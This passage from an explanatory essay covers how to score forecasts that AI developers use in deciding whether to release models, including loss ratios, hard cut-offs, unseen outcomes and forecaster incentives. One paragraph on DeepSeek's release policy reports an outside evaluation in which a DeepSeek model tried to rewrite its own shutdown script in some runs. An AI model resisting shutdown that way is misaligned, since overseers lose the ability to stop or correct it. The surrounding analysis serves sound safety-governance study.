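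With a risk that high, the relative harm of a miss hardly matters. The policy is worthwhile to anyone who thinks the catastrophe is at least a fifth as bad as losing the five years of service (0.13/0.67). If the initial risk were 0.1% and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, the catastrophe would have to be about 146 times as bad. The relative harm of a miss therefore matters most when the risk is small, which is also when forecasters have the least evidence.

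### Losses that fall on other people

A trader mostly loses her own money, but when a developer releases a dangerous model, other people bear much of the harm. Suppose such a miss causes a total loss of 19, of which the developer bears 4, and a false alarm, where the developer holds back a safe model, causes it a loss of 1. To minimize its own expected loss, the developer should hold back a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 20%. If everyone's losses count, that cut-off is 5%. For a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer expects to lose 0.4 by releasing it and 0.9 by holding it back, so it releases the model. Counting everyone's losses, the expected loss from releasing it is 1.9, compared with 0.9 from holding it back.

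Outsiders also lose from false alarms, because they go without a useful model. If their loss adds another 1 to the total, the cut-off based on everyone's losses rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Whoever calculates the decision loss has to decide whose losses to include, and a score based only on the developer's losses will favour forecasters who suit the developer.

### What happens when the ratio changes

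People who agree on every fact may still disagree about L/C, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. One person may set it at 4 and another at 999.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, divided into four groups of 250, each model's true chance of being dangerous is 0.05%, 0.5%, 3% or 10%, depending on its group. An accurate forecaster reports those chances. Two others, trained on decision loss at a ratio of 19, have learned only to separate the riskiest group from the rest. Both report 10% for the riskiest group. For the other 750 models, one reports 1.2%, their true average, and the other reports 0.01%. The table shows the expected loss from following each forecaster, where a false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

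| L/C | Cut-off | Accurate forecaster | 1.2% for the safer 750 | 0.01% for the safer 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 394 | 394 | 394 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 604 | 966 | 1,104 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 841 | 966 | 9,091 |

At a ratio of 19, all three forecasters have the same decision loss. At 99, the forecaster who says 1.2% leads the developer to hold back every model, including 500 that it should release. The forecaster who says 0.01% leads the developer to release 250 models with a 3% chance of being dangerous. At 999, her forecasts lead to more than ten times the loss of the accurate ones. A ratio can also be wrong in the other direction. For example, forecaster B did better than A at 19 to 1 but worse at 4 to 1.

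Stricter ratios also require far more evidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous model, a developer needs 59 outcomes if 5% of models are dangerous, 299 if 1% are, and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are.

One response is to score forecasts over many ratios, with extra weight on the high ones. MacKay describes a score for rare events such as earthquakes, where higher scores are better. A forecaster who reports q gets 1 − q, plus log q if the event happens. Her expected score is p log q + 1 − q, which is highest when q equals the true chance p, so the score is strictly proper. It gives the same total weight to cut-offs from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and from 10% to 100%.

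That suits people who can't agree on the ratio to within a factor of ten. On the 750 safer models, the forecaster who says 0.01% gets less than twice the penalty of the one who says 1.2% under the Brier score, but about seven times the penalty under MacKay's score.

### Attempts to settle the costs

With a direct limit on risk, like the one for US aircraft, nobody has to state L/C for each decision. Koessler and colleagues also cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They propose choosing such a limit for AI, modeling how a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit.

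Suppose a regulator applied the upper nuclear limit to each release, and that releasing a dangerous model led to the harm in question 1 time in 100. The developer could then release a model only if the chance that it was dangerous was below 1%. If the harm followed 1 time in 1,000, the threshold would be 10%. A risk limit shifts the debate from L/C to the limit and the harm forecast.

Koessler and colleagues don't think this removes the value judgments. Someone still has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and choose how to treat uncertainty. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these judgments. They also warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, though a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to adjust the acceptable risk to suit a product.

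*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model.

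Their calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They compare the harm a model would add with the $1 billion of damage that California's SB-53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, expected harm would stay below that benchmark only if access fell to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies a public release would add about $67 billion of expected harm a year.

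That figure is too uncertain to set a cut-off. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricted access themselves, for illustration. They note that $1 billion is a limit for a single incident, while their estimate adds up a year of attacks. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to propose any number. They don't intend the calculation to decide releases, and they propose a separate trigger for stronger cyber safeguards, which is whether a model can ever complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

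Even a reliable estimate of expected harm isn't enough to set a cut-off, because the cut-off also depends on the benefits people would lose if the developer held the model back.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the harm with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. Suppose convincing phishing messages fool 5% of recipients and clumsy ones fool 1%. If a new model raises the share of convincing messages from 30% to 80%, the share of recipients fooled rises from 2.2% to 4.2%. When new test results change one link, the network recalculates the rest.

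Jackson and colleagues work through phishing as a case study and deliberately propose no single threshold. Working through a case this way lets people who dispute L/C find out where they disagree. Two people who assign very different values to L may differ about how often attacks succeed, which evidence can settle, or about how bad a successful attack would be, which evidence may not settle.

### The worry about inflated estimates

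Critics of catastrophe estimates can point out that a large enough L makes the forecast irrelevant. If someone claims that a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a risk of about one in a million. No test of an AI model can establish a risk that low, so the developer would hold back every model. Decision loss would then favour a forecaster who called every model dangerous, and sick people who could have used a harmless model in the meantime would be worse off.

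Averaging different opinions doesn't solve this. Suppose a panel gives a 90% chance that the right ratio is 19 and a 10% chance that it is 999. The average is 117, which lowers the cut-off from 5% to about 0.85%. The estimate of 999 contributes about 100 of that 117, so an advocate can change the decision by naming a large enough number. This is a valid concern, and it applies more to decision loss than to proper scores, because decision loss uses the disputed ratio to calculate the score.

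But catastrophe estimates can also be too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts tend to infer future risks from past ones, and so leave out harms that nobody has yet imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and damage of each. US terrorism insurance already works partly this way. In 2024, a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

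Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain overreaction as well as complacency, because underwriters would ask how likely each part of a vivid story is. Keeping the two groups independent matters because people who write a frightening scenario may overrate its probability. The underwriters would still have little data on AI catastrophes, so their prices would be careful guesses.

A developer can also avoid choosing L by calculating which values of L/C would justify a release. Releasing a model with a forecast of p makes sense only if L/C is below (1 − p)/p. A developer who releases at a forecast of 3% is acting as if a miss is less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.5%, the limit is 199 times. Critics can compare that limit with their own estimate of L/C, whether they think catastrophe estimates are inflated or too low.

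## What a hard cut-off does to training and to the forecast required

A developer that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 5%, so it releases a model at a forecast of 4.9% but not at 5.1%. This jump makes it hard to train a forecasting procedure on decision loss, because a small improvement to most forecasts doesn't change the decision, and so doesn't change the loss. A hard cut-off can also require a more detailed forecast, because a developer that compares a model's predicted test score with a threshold needs to know how far off the prediction might be, as well as the average score to expect.

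### How the training signal disappears

For a single model, decision loss is flat on each side of the cut-off. Liu shows that expected decision loss, which averages over the possible outcomes, also has zero slope at almost every forecast.

Averaged over many past models, the loss changes gradually as the developer adjusts its procedure, because each adjustment pushes only a few forecasts across 5%. But training software computes a slope of zero, because it adds up the slopes for individual models, which are all zero.

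Raeth and Ludwig trace the missing slope to the limits on what a decision maker can do. Their derivation applies to releases if r stands for the fraction of a full release, from 0 to 1, and q for the forecast. The expected cost is 19qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which changes by 20q − 1 per unit of r. At a forecast of 3% that is −0.4, so releasing more always looks cheaper and the developer goes to the upper limit, r = 1. The standard conditions for a best action under limits (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) require that at this limit

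(20q − 1) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0,

where μ is the rate at which the developer would gain by going past the limit. Here μ is 0.4. If the forecast rises to 3.1%, μ falls to 0.38 and r stays at 1. The action can't move until μ reaches zero, at a forecast of exactly 5%. A yes-or-no release is therefore stuck at one limit or the other at every other forecast.

Training works better when the best action lies between the limits. With the penalty from the earlier example, r² + (1 − r)², this happens for forecasts below 15%. Above 15%, r stays at zero, so decision loss does nothing to lower a 30% forecast for a harmless model.

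Raeth and Ludwig found a blind spot of this kind in their artificial test. For some inputs, the model trained on the energy score alone set protection to zero, the lowest level allowed. For some of these inputs, the blind spot remained no matter how much weight the decision loss had.

When a small change in the forecast doesn't change the action, the proper score is the only part of a combined loss with a slope, and it has less weight than it would have alone. For a dangerous model with a forecast of 3%, the slope of the Brier score is −1.94. If decision loss has 90% of the weight, the combined slope is only −0.194, so models whose actions can still change will dominate the training. Raeth and Ludwig give much the same reason for their slightly worse forecasts of winds in which turbines run at full power. In those winds, a change in the forecast barely affects how much power the operator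 should promise, so training relied mainly on the energy score, which had reduced weight.

### What smoothing gives up

A penalty restores the slope by treating the decision as if the developer could release part of a model. A larger penalty gives more forecasts a slope but makes the training problem less like the real decision.

Of the 100 models in the earlier example, fifty have a true 2% chance of being dangerous and fifty have a true 10% chance. Forecaster A says 2% and 4%, so the developer releases them all. A borderline forecaster says 4.9% and 5.1%, which leads to the best possible release decisions. The table shows the expected loss from following each forecaster when the penalty is multiplied by different amounts.

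| Multiplier on the penalty | Forecasts with a slope | Loss with A | Loss with the borderline forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the real decision) | None | 114 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 4.5% to 5.5% | 114 | 96 |
| 1 | Below 15% | 102 | 104 |

With the large penalty, A scores slightly better in training, even though its forecasts lead to far worse releases. With the small penalty, the ranking is right, but both of A's forecasts lie where the slope is zero, so training can't improve them. A developer could start with a large penalty and shrink it during training. It could also add the Brier score to the training objective, which would push A's 4% up towards 10% whatever the size of the penalty.

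Raeth and Ludwig also smooth the outcome. In their frost problem, damage rises along a steep S-shaped curve around 0 °C instead of jumping there. If a developer did the same around a cut-off of 75 on a capability test, a score of 74 might count as 38% of a crossing and a score of 76 as 62%. That may describe the danger better than a jump, since a model that scores 76 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 74. But a policy with a cut-off at 75 treats the two models differently, and a procedure trained on the smooth curve won't be especially good at distinguishing them.

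### When the average isn't enough

Liu distinguishes problems with uncertain costs from problems with uncertain limits. A driver choosing the cheaper of two routes needs to know only the average cost of each. A hospital that expects 60 patients on average and has 60 beds will run short about half the time, so the average is a poor guide to how many beds it needs. The hospital could plan for every possible number of patients, or accept a small chance of running short, which operations researchers call a chance constraint.

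Liu's main example is a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing the demand. Suppose a copy costs 1 and each missed sale costs 20. One more copy always adds 1 to the cost, and it saves 20 if the seller would otherwise have sold out. The seller should therefore keep adding copies until the chance of selling out falls to 1/20. In general, if a copy costs c and a missed sale costs p, the best order is the (p − c)/p quantile of demand, which here is the 95th percentile.

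Every linear problem like this has a second form, the dual, in which the limits move into the objective. Liu explains that the average still isn't enough in this form, because the value of relaxing a limit depends on what happens. For example, an extra newspaper is worth 20 if the seller runs out and nothing otherwise.

When a developer forecasts a capability score, a release threshold makes the decision depend on the forecast's spread as well as its average. Suppose the average forecast is 60, the threshold is 75, and the developer may release a model only if its chance of crossing the threshold is at most 5%. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, the threshold is 15/8 = 1.875 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of crossing it is 3.0%. If the standard deviation is 10, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the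 chance is 6.7%. The developer may release the model in the first case but not in the second.

The required margin follows from the 95th percentile of the normal distribution, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the average:

average + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 75.

The average must stay below 61.8 (a margin of 13.2 points) if the standard deviation is 8, and below 58.6 (a margin of 16.4 points) if it is 10.

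This problem comes from the hard cut-off. If each extra point on the score added the same amount of harm, the developer could calculate the expected harm from the average score alone. The problem also disappears if the forecaster reports the chance of crossing the cut-off, because that chance already accounts for the spread of possible scores. But she still has to estimate the spread, which a proper score for the whole distribution tests and squared error on the average score does not.

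Estimating the spread takes a lot of data. The decision in this example changes at a standard deviation of 9.1. Suppose the true value is 10 and the developer estimates it from 20 past forecasts that were right on average. The estimate has about a one in three chance of falling below 9.1, in which case the developer wrongly releases the model.

The errors in real capability forecasts may be even larger. Pimpale and colleagues' six methods for forecasting benchmark scores had typical errors of 8.2 to 19.7 percentage points. If those errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, a 5% limit would require margins of 13 to 32 points.

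The required margin also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially when the limit is strict. Under a limit of 0.1%, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 requires a margin of about 25 points. A distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) requires about 47 points. A sample of 20 past errors is too small to distinguish these distributions, because the difference lies in events that almost never happen.

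### What decision training does with a missing spread

Suppose a forecasting model reports only an average, and the developer's software assumes a standard deviation of 8 when the true value is 10. Training on decision loss can compensate by raising every forecast near the cut-off by 3.3 points. The forecasting model would then report 63.3 when the true average is 60, and the developer would correctly hold back the AI model being assessed.

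The correction works only for this limit. If the developer tightened the limit to 1%, the forecasts would need to be 4.7 points too high. With a shift of only 3.3 points, the developer would release some models with a 1.4% chance of crossing. Anyone else who read the forecasts would also get the wrong average.

A developer can borrow a better approach from the newspaper seller's problem. Unlike a yes-or-no release, an order can change by one copy at a time, so its cost has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. Each copy too many adds 1 to the cost, and each copy too few adds 19 (the missed sale, less the price of the copy). The developer can use the same penalties to train a forecast of the 95th percentile of a model's score, counting 19 for each point the actual score is above the forecast and 1 for each point it is below.

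If the forecast's 95th percentile is below the line, the chance of crossing is below 5%. The training signal never disappears, and the 19-to-1 ratio still shapes the forecast. The forecast remains useful if the policy moves the line from 75 to 80, but it won't help someone with a cut-off of 20%, who needs the 80th percentile.

This approach has its own limitation. Liu cites examples with several products in which no single set of predicted demands leads to the best order. A developer that caps the combined risk from several capabilities could have the same problem. Suppose a model has a 3.0% chance of crossing a biology line and the same chance of crossing a cyber line. The chance that it crosses at least one is 3.0% if it always crosses both or neither, and about 6% if the two are independent. Under a combined limit of 5%, the developer needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and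 it can't learn that from separate percentiles for each capability.

### Margins in developers' policies

Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The policy didn't specify a distance, and Anthropic had already dropped its fixed sixfold buffer. It did require a new round of full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model.

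The margin therefore had to cover both uncertainty about the model on the day of the test and any rise in its score before the next full test. Suppose that quadrupling effective compute adds 10 points to the score in the example above. A model forecast at 60 would reach 70 before the next full test, and with a standard deviation of 8 its chance of crossing the cut-off would be about 27%. To stay within the 5% limit throughout, its forecast would have to start below 51.8.

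Anthropic recognised this problem. Its staff had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round, and the company hoped eventually to make these forecasts reliable enough for risk judgments. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in further training. In the example, allowing only a doubling, worth 5 points, would raise the highest acceptable starting score to 56.8.

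Anthropic used an easier test as a margin for the two thresholds on automating AI research. It considered a model safely below both if the model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This avoids estimating a standard deviation, but someone still has to judge how far such tasks are from the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, announced a different kind of margin on 3 December 2026. Its policy, as described by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk:

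- L1 models pose less risk than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release their weights.
- L2 models match or exceed that model but fall short of the frontier. They need further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek may not release their weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and a red line, and the company documents that margin internally.

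DeepSeek must also record how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, and where the uncertainty comes from. A developer needs this information to set a margin, but 程 lists quantifying the margin as one of the problems the industry still has to solve. The margin must be "documented", which means that someone at DeepSeek must write it down, but outsiders can't tell from that whether it corresponds to a 5% or a 0.1% risk.

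The tiers also depend on other companies' models, so anyone forecasting a future model's tier has to forecast the line too. Suppose the forecast for a model's score is 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and the forecast for the best rival's score is 75 with a standard deviation of 6. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. The model then has a 6.7% chance of reaching the rival's score, compared with a 3.0% chance of reaching a line fixed at 75.

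One model may need separate forecasts for separate kinds of release. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek plans to open a model, it will test the model without the filters on its hosted service, because those filters don't come with the weights. In an outside evaluation described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them. If the limit were 20%, only the hosted version would pass. DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for hosted and open releases.

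### Fixed triggers in disaster relief and weather

Relief agencies also use hard cut-offs. Under forecast-based financing, the Red Cross and other agencies agree in advance to pay for measures such as evacuations or cash grants once a forecast reaches a set trigger, so the money can arrive before the flood or storm.

How much an agency needs to know about the spread of a forecast distribution depends on the trigger. Suppose it pays out when the chance that a river will rise above 8 metres exceeds 50%. If the distribution is symmetric, the agency needs only the average, because the chance exceeds 50% exactly when the average is above 8. With a trigger of 5%, it also needs the spread. If the average is 7 metres, the chance of passing 8 is about 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and about 11% with one of 0.8. A good record with triggers near 50% would therefore be weak evidence of whether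 forecasters can support a release cut-off of 5%.

Raeth and Ludwig's wind and frost problems also have hard cut-offs, at the turbines' shutdown speed and at freezing point. But the decision maker can promise any amount of power or choose any level of frost protection, so training usually has a gradient to follow. Decision loss began to affect the frost forecasts when it had 10% to 20% of the weight. In the wind problem, improvements near shutdown speed required a weight of about 50% to 70%.

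The difference comes from how often a forecast includes values on both sides of the cut-off. Many winter temperature forecasts include values above and below freezing, while turbines reach shutdown speed in only about 5% of observations. Dangerous capabilities are rare too, so a developer would probably have to weight decision loss heavily for it to have much effect.

Low cut-offs cause a further problem for forecasting models that produce samples. With ten samples per case, the number Raeth and Ludwig used in training, the smallest chance above zero is 10%, which is over a 5% cut-off. If the true chance of crossing the line is 3.0%, at least one of the ten samples will cross it about 27% of the time, and the developer will wrongly hold the AI model back. If the true chance is 6.7%, about half the time no sample will cross the line, and the developer will wrongly release the AI model.

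At 19 to 1, deciding from ten samples raises the expected loss by about 18% in both cases. In Raeth and Ludwig's artificial test, where the level of protection could vary smoothly, it raised the expected loss by at most about 2.4%. More samples reduce the problem. With 200, a developer would wrongly hold back the model with a 3.0% chance only about 4% of the time.

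## Forecasts whose outcome is never seen, and forecasters with a stake

A developer that wrongly holds back a model may never find out, because nobody uses the model and its effects are never seen. Decision loss and proper scores both need an outcome, and here the decision based on the forecast has prevented one.

A harm forecast, such as the chance that someone uses the model in a serious attack within a year of its release, resolves only if the developer releases the model. A capability forecast can resolve either way, because testers can keep examining a model that the public can't use. Before Astra's public release, OpenAI used such testing to settle whether the model met the company's Critical threshold. False alarms and misses depend on what the model can do, so further testing can in principle score both.

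Someone still has to do that testing. A company that has held back a valuable model has a strong reason to keep testing it, but a company that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to, as with Claude Mythos 5. For some capabilities, such as designing a new weapon, the decisive test would be too dangerous to run. The main later evidence is then whether anyone comes to harm, and that evidence is available only if the model is released.

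### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the decisions one hopes to improve. Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody sees whether the defendant would have turned up in court or committed another crime. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment only on the loans they make.

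Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy on the cases whose outcomes are seen may overstate true accuracy, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

Suppose a developer can learn whether a model is dangerous only by releasing it. The table applies this assumption to the running example of 100 models, half with a 2% chance of being dangerous and half with a 10% chance, with the usual losses of 1 and 19.

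| Policy | Expected loss the developer can see | Full expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release all 100 | 114 | 114 |
| Hold back the riskier 50 | 19 | 64 |
| Hold back all 100 | 0 | 94 |

Releasing nothing looks like the best policy if policies are judged only by visible losses. Proper scores have a similar problem. An accurate forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.055 over all 100 models but 0.020 over the safer 50, so she looks better if her employer releases only those 50.

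The developer can still tell from the visible record whether a stricter policy would have been better. If one of the fifty released models proved dangerous, holding them all back would have replaced a loss of 19 with a loss of 49, one for each false alarm, so the developer was right to release that group. The developer can't tell whether it should also have released the other fifty, which would have been better if at most two of them were dangerous and worse if three or more were. Liu and colleagues use similar reasoning in their study of accuracy and fairness, where they look for alternative rules that would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

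### Ways to fill the gap

The classic correction is inverse-probability weighting. If a developer releases one in five models of a certain kind, each released model counts five times, once for itself and four times for models the developer held back. Liu and colleagues give two conditions for using this method. Among models with the same recorded features, release must be unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, and every kind of model must have a real chance of release.

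A hard cut-off violates the second condition, because the chance of release above 5% is zero and no weighting can make up for outcomes that never occur. The first condition is doubtful too, because a release committee may have read test transcripts that nobody turned into recorded features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when there are no unrecorded factors.

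Doctors face a similar problem when they predict whether a patient will recover from a brain injury, because their treatment decisions determine which recoveries can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) finds weighting hard to justify when those decisions depend on the same prognosis that the model is meant to support. It uses experts' judgments of what would have happened instead. A developer could also ask a panel what would have happened if it had released the models it held back, but the panel's answers would themselves be forecasts that nobody could check.

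A pause in training can also hide the outcome of a timing forecast, because nobody learns when the company's next model would have crossed the threshold. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) studies events that had not yet happened when observation stopped. Weighted scores can handle these cases if the weights are based on whatever stopped the observation and not on the forecast being scored. Otherwise the ranking of forecasters can reverse. This is a problem for AI developers, because an alarming forecast may be the reason for the pause.

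Another remedy uses differences between decision makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one decision maker would have rejected may have gone, more or less by chance, to another who accepted it. AI companies don't assign models to decision makers at random. The nearest equivalent is a rival's release of a similar model, which might show what would have happened if the company had released its own, provided the two models and their safeguards are alike enough.

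**Staged release.** A developer can also release a model to a small group first, which produces some outcomes, but the absence of harm in a small trial is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a trial with vetted users and a 30% chance in six months of general release. A developer that starts with a 10% forecast that its model is dangerous should lower it only to 9.8% after a trial with no incident. Even six months of general release without an incident would lower a 10% forecast only to 7.2%, still above the 5% cut-off. Staged release is more useful for what early users discover about the model's abilities, although vetted users are the least likely to try to misuse it.

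**Intermediate events.** Scorers can use more frequent events, as Abaluck proposes for outside evaluators. Many of these events, such as an unreleased model's score on a laboratory troubleshooting test, resolve even if the developer never releases the model, which removes much of the selection problem. But a forecaster with a good record on them still hasn't been scored on the last steps, namely whether someone would try to misuse the model and whether they would succeed.

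### When the forecast chooses which outcome appears

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the outcome will be observed whatever the forecaster says. If her forecast determines the action, she can influence which of her predictions are scored.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example, in which one action has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. The decision maker picks whichever action the forecaster rates higher, then grades her with the logarithmic score on that action alone. If she is honest, the decision maker picks the better action and her expected penalty is 0.69. If she reports 20% for the better action and an honest 25% for the worse one, the decision maker picks the worse one, and her expected penalty falls to 0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

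A forecaster may also steer the decision towards an action she knows more about than others do. This can happen in a decision market, where traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser then chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two programmers. Market forecasts put their chances of finishing a project on time at 60% and 80%, but an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. She can earn money only by correcting the 60% forecast, and only if the manager hires that programmer, so she pretends that the better programmer is incompetent.

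The liar loses no money because the manager cancels all bets on the programmer she didn't hire. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that manipulating a market costs nothing if the market is later voided.

If a developer holds back a model, the forecast about it may never be scored. Suppose an evaluator believes a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and only releasing it would show whether it is. The developer holds back any model with a forecast above 5%, and the evaluator's employer counts the Brier penalties on her resolved forecasts.

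| Her report | Developer's action | Her expected penalty | Expected decision loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (honest) | Releases the model | 0.0384 | 0.76 |
| 6% | Holds it back | 0 | 0.96 |

A forecaster who exaggerates the danger avoids any penalty, and nobody can ever show that she was wrong. The developer withholds a model that it should have released.

One repair is to pay her a fee for every forecast that resolves. If the fee is 0.0475, the expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast of 5%, she gains from a release exactly when she believes the chance is below 5%, so she has no reason to lie. If the fee is 0.10, she also gains from the release of a model she thinks has an 8% chance of being dangerous, and would report just under 5% to get it released. The right fee depends on the cut-off, so the same score no longer works for every user. The score also gives her no reason to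 distinguish 6% from 60%, since neither forecast resolves.

### What random decisions would repair

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a way to reward honest forecasts about every action. The decision maker must give each action some chance of being chosen, then divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the action taken had of being chosen.

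Suppose the developer usually follows the 5% cut-off but takes the opposite action 1% of the time. When it releases a model that the cut-off would have held back, it multiplies the evaluator's penalty by 100, which offsets the 1% chance of release. Her expected penalty is now 0.0384 if she honestly reports 4% and 0.0388 if she reports 6%, so exaggerating no longer lowers it.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be chosen, and the rarely chosen ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

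Nobody would decide a dangerous release at random. For the riskier fifty models in the running example, a 1% chance of release adds only about 0.5 to the total expected loss. But if the draw selected a model that was 90% likely to enable a catastrophe, the developer would have to release it. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Evaluators who expected the developer to back out would again have the incentive to exaggerate. Making the random release rarer doesn't help either, because the payments grow as the chance shrinks. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss then has no upper limit.

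A developer could safely randomise its testing instead. It might choose one model in five at random for a long and expensive examination, whatever the forecast, and count each resulting score five times. Evaluators would then have the same incentives as if every model were examined. This works for capability forecasts if the examination is reliable, but it can't resolve harm forecasts.

Hudson proposes competition as another alternative to random decisions. Two forecasters predict the result of each action, and each one's score is her own accuracy minus her rival's. If one evaluator exaggerates the danger and the developer holds the model back, both evaluators score zero, the same score she could expect from honesty. Her rival can do better by reporting a probability low enough to get the model released, because the exaggerated forecast then scores worse than the rival's. Hudson proves that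 at least one equilibrium exists and that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action. In small simulated environments, training forecasters this way also removed manipulation they had already learned.

The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. One version also requires the decision maker to act on the more favourable forecast for each action. For a release, that would mean trusting the forecaster who sees less danger. Another version averages the two forecasts. Neither version helps if both forecasters work for the same company and want the same decision.

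### Paying for the result

A decision maker can also give the forecaster a share in the result. Relative to holding a model back, releasing a harmless one gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses 19. An evaluator with a 1% share gains 0.01 in the first case and loses 0.19 in the second. She gets nothing if the developer holds the model back, so nobody needs to know what that model would have done. Her expected payment from a release is positive exactly when the chance of danger is below 5%, so she wants the same decision as someone who counts the full gains and losses.

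In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scoring rule that rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares like these. By offering shares at a range of prices, the decision maker can also learn how valuable the forecaster expects the recommended action to be.

Such a rule can reliably reveal only the expected value. If two releases have the same expected value, but one carries a small risk of catastrophe and the other a larger risk of modest harm, the forecaster has no incentive to say which is which, even though regulators with different priorities would want to know. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that, in general, forecasters must not hold positions that profit from failure, so they cannot bet against a release as traders bet against a company.

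Paying the forecaster a share of the result's value works when the decision maker can measure the result and put a value on it. Hudson points out that this value is often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or her ability to report honestly. A catastrophe could do either, and could also leave the forecaster owing far more than she could pay.

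### Companies that forecast their own models

A developer already has a stake in its releases, but it doesn't bear the whole loss when one goes wrong. In the earlier example, it bore only 4 of the 19 lost in a miss, so its own cut-off was 20% instead of 5%. Making it legally liable for the whole loss would lower its cut-off to 5%. But if it could pay only 4 before going bankrupt, its cut-off would stay at 20% despite the extra liability.

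Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. For example, a mayor asks for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier assumes that the outcome is observed whatever the mayor decides, as it would be for a capability question that later testing will settle. The example shows that observing every outcome doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

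Suppose an evaluator's bonus falls by $10,000 for every 0.01 of Brier penalty. She believes a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but the developer will release it if she says just under 5%. That lie raises her expected penalty by about 0.05² = 0.0025, or about $2,500. If company shares or a promotion make the release worth more than that to her, she gains by understating the danger. If she believed the chance was 30%, the same lie would cost her about $62,500.

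Deterring a whole company this way looks hopeless. By the same calculation, if a release is worth $100 million to the developer, deterring this lie at a belief of 10% would require a fine of $40 billion per point of Brier score, and nobody will attach stakes like that to a forecast. A proper score makes honest reporting the best choice only for someone who cares about little besides the score.

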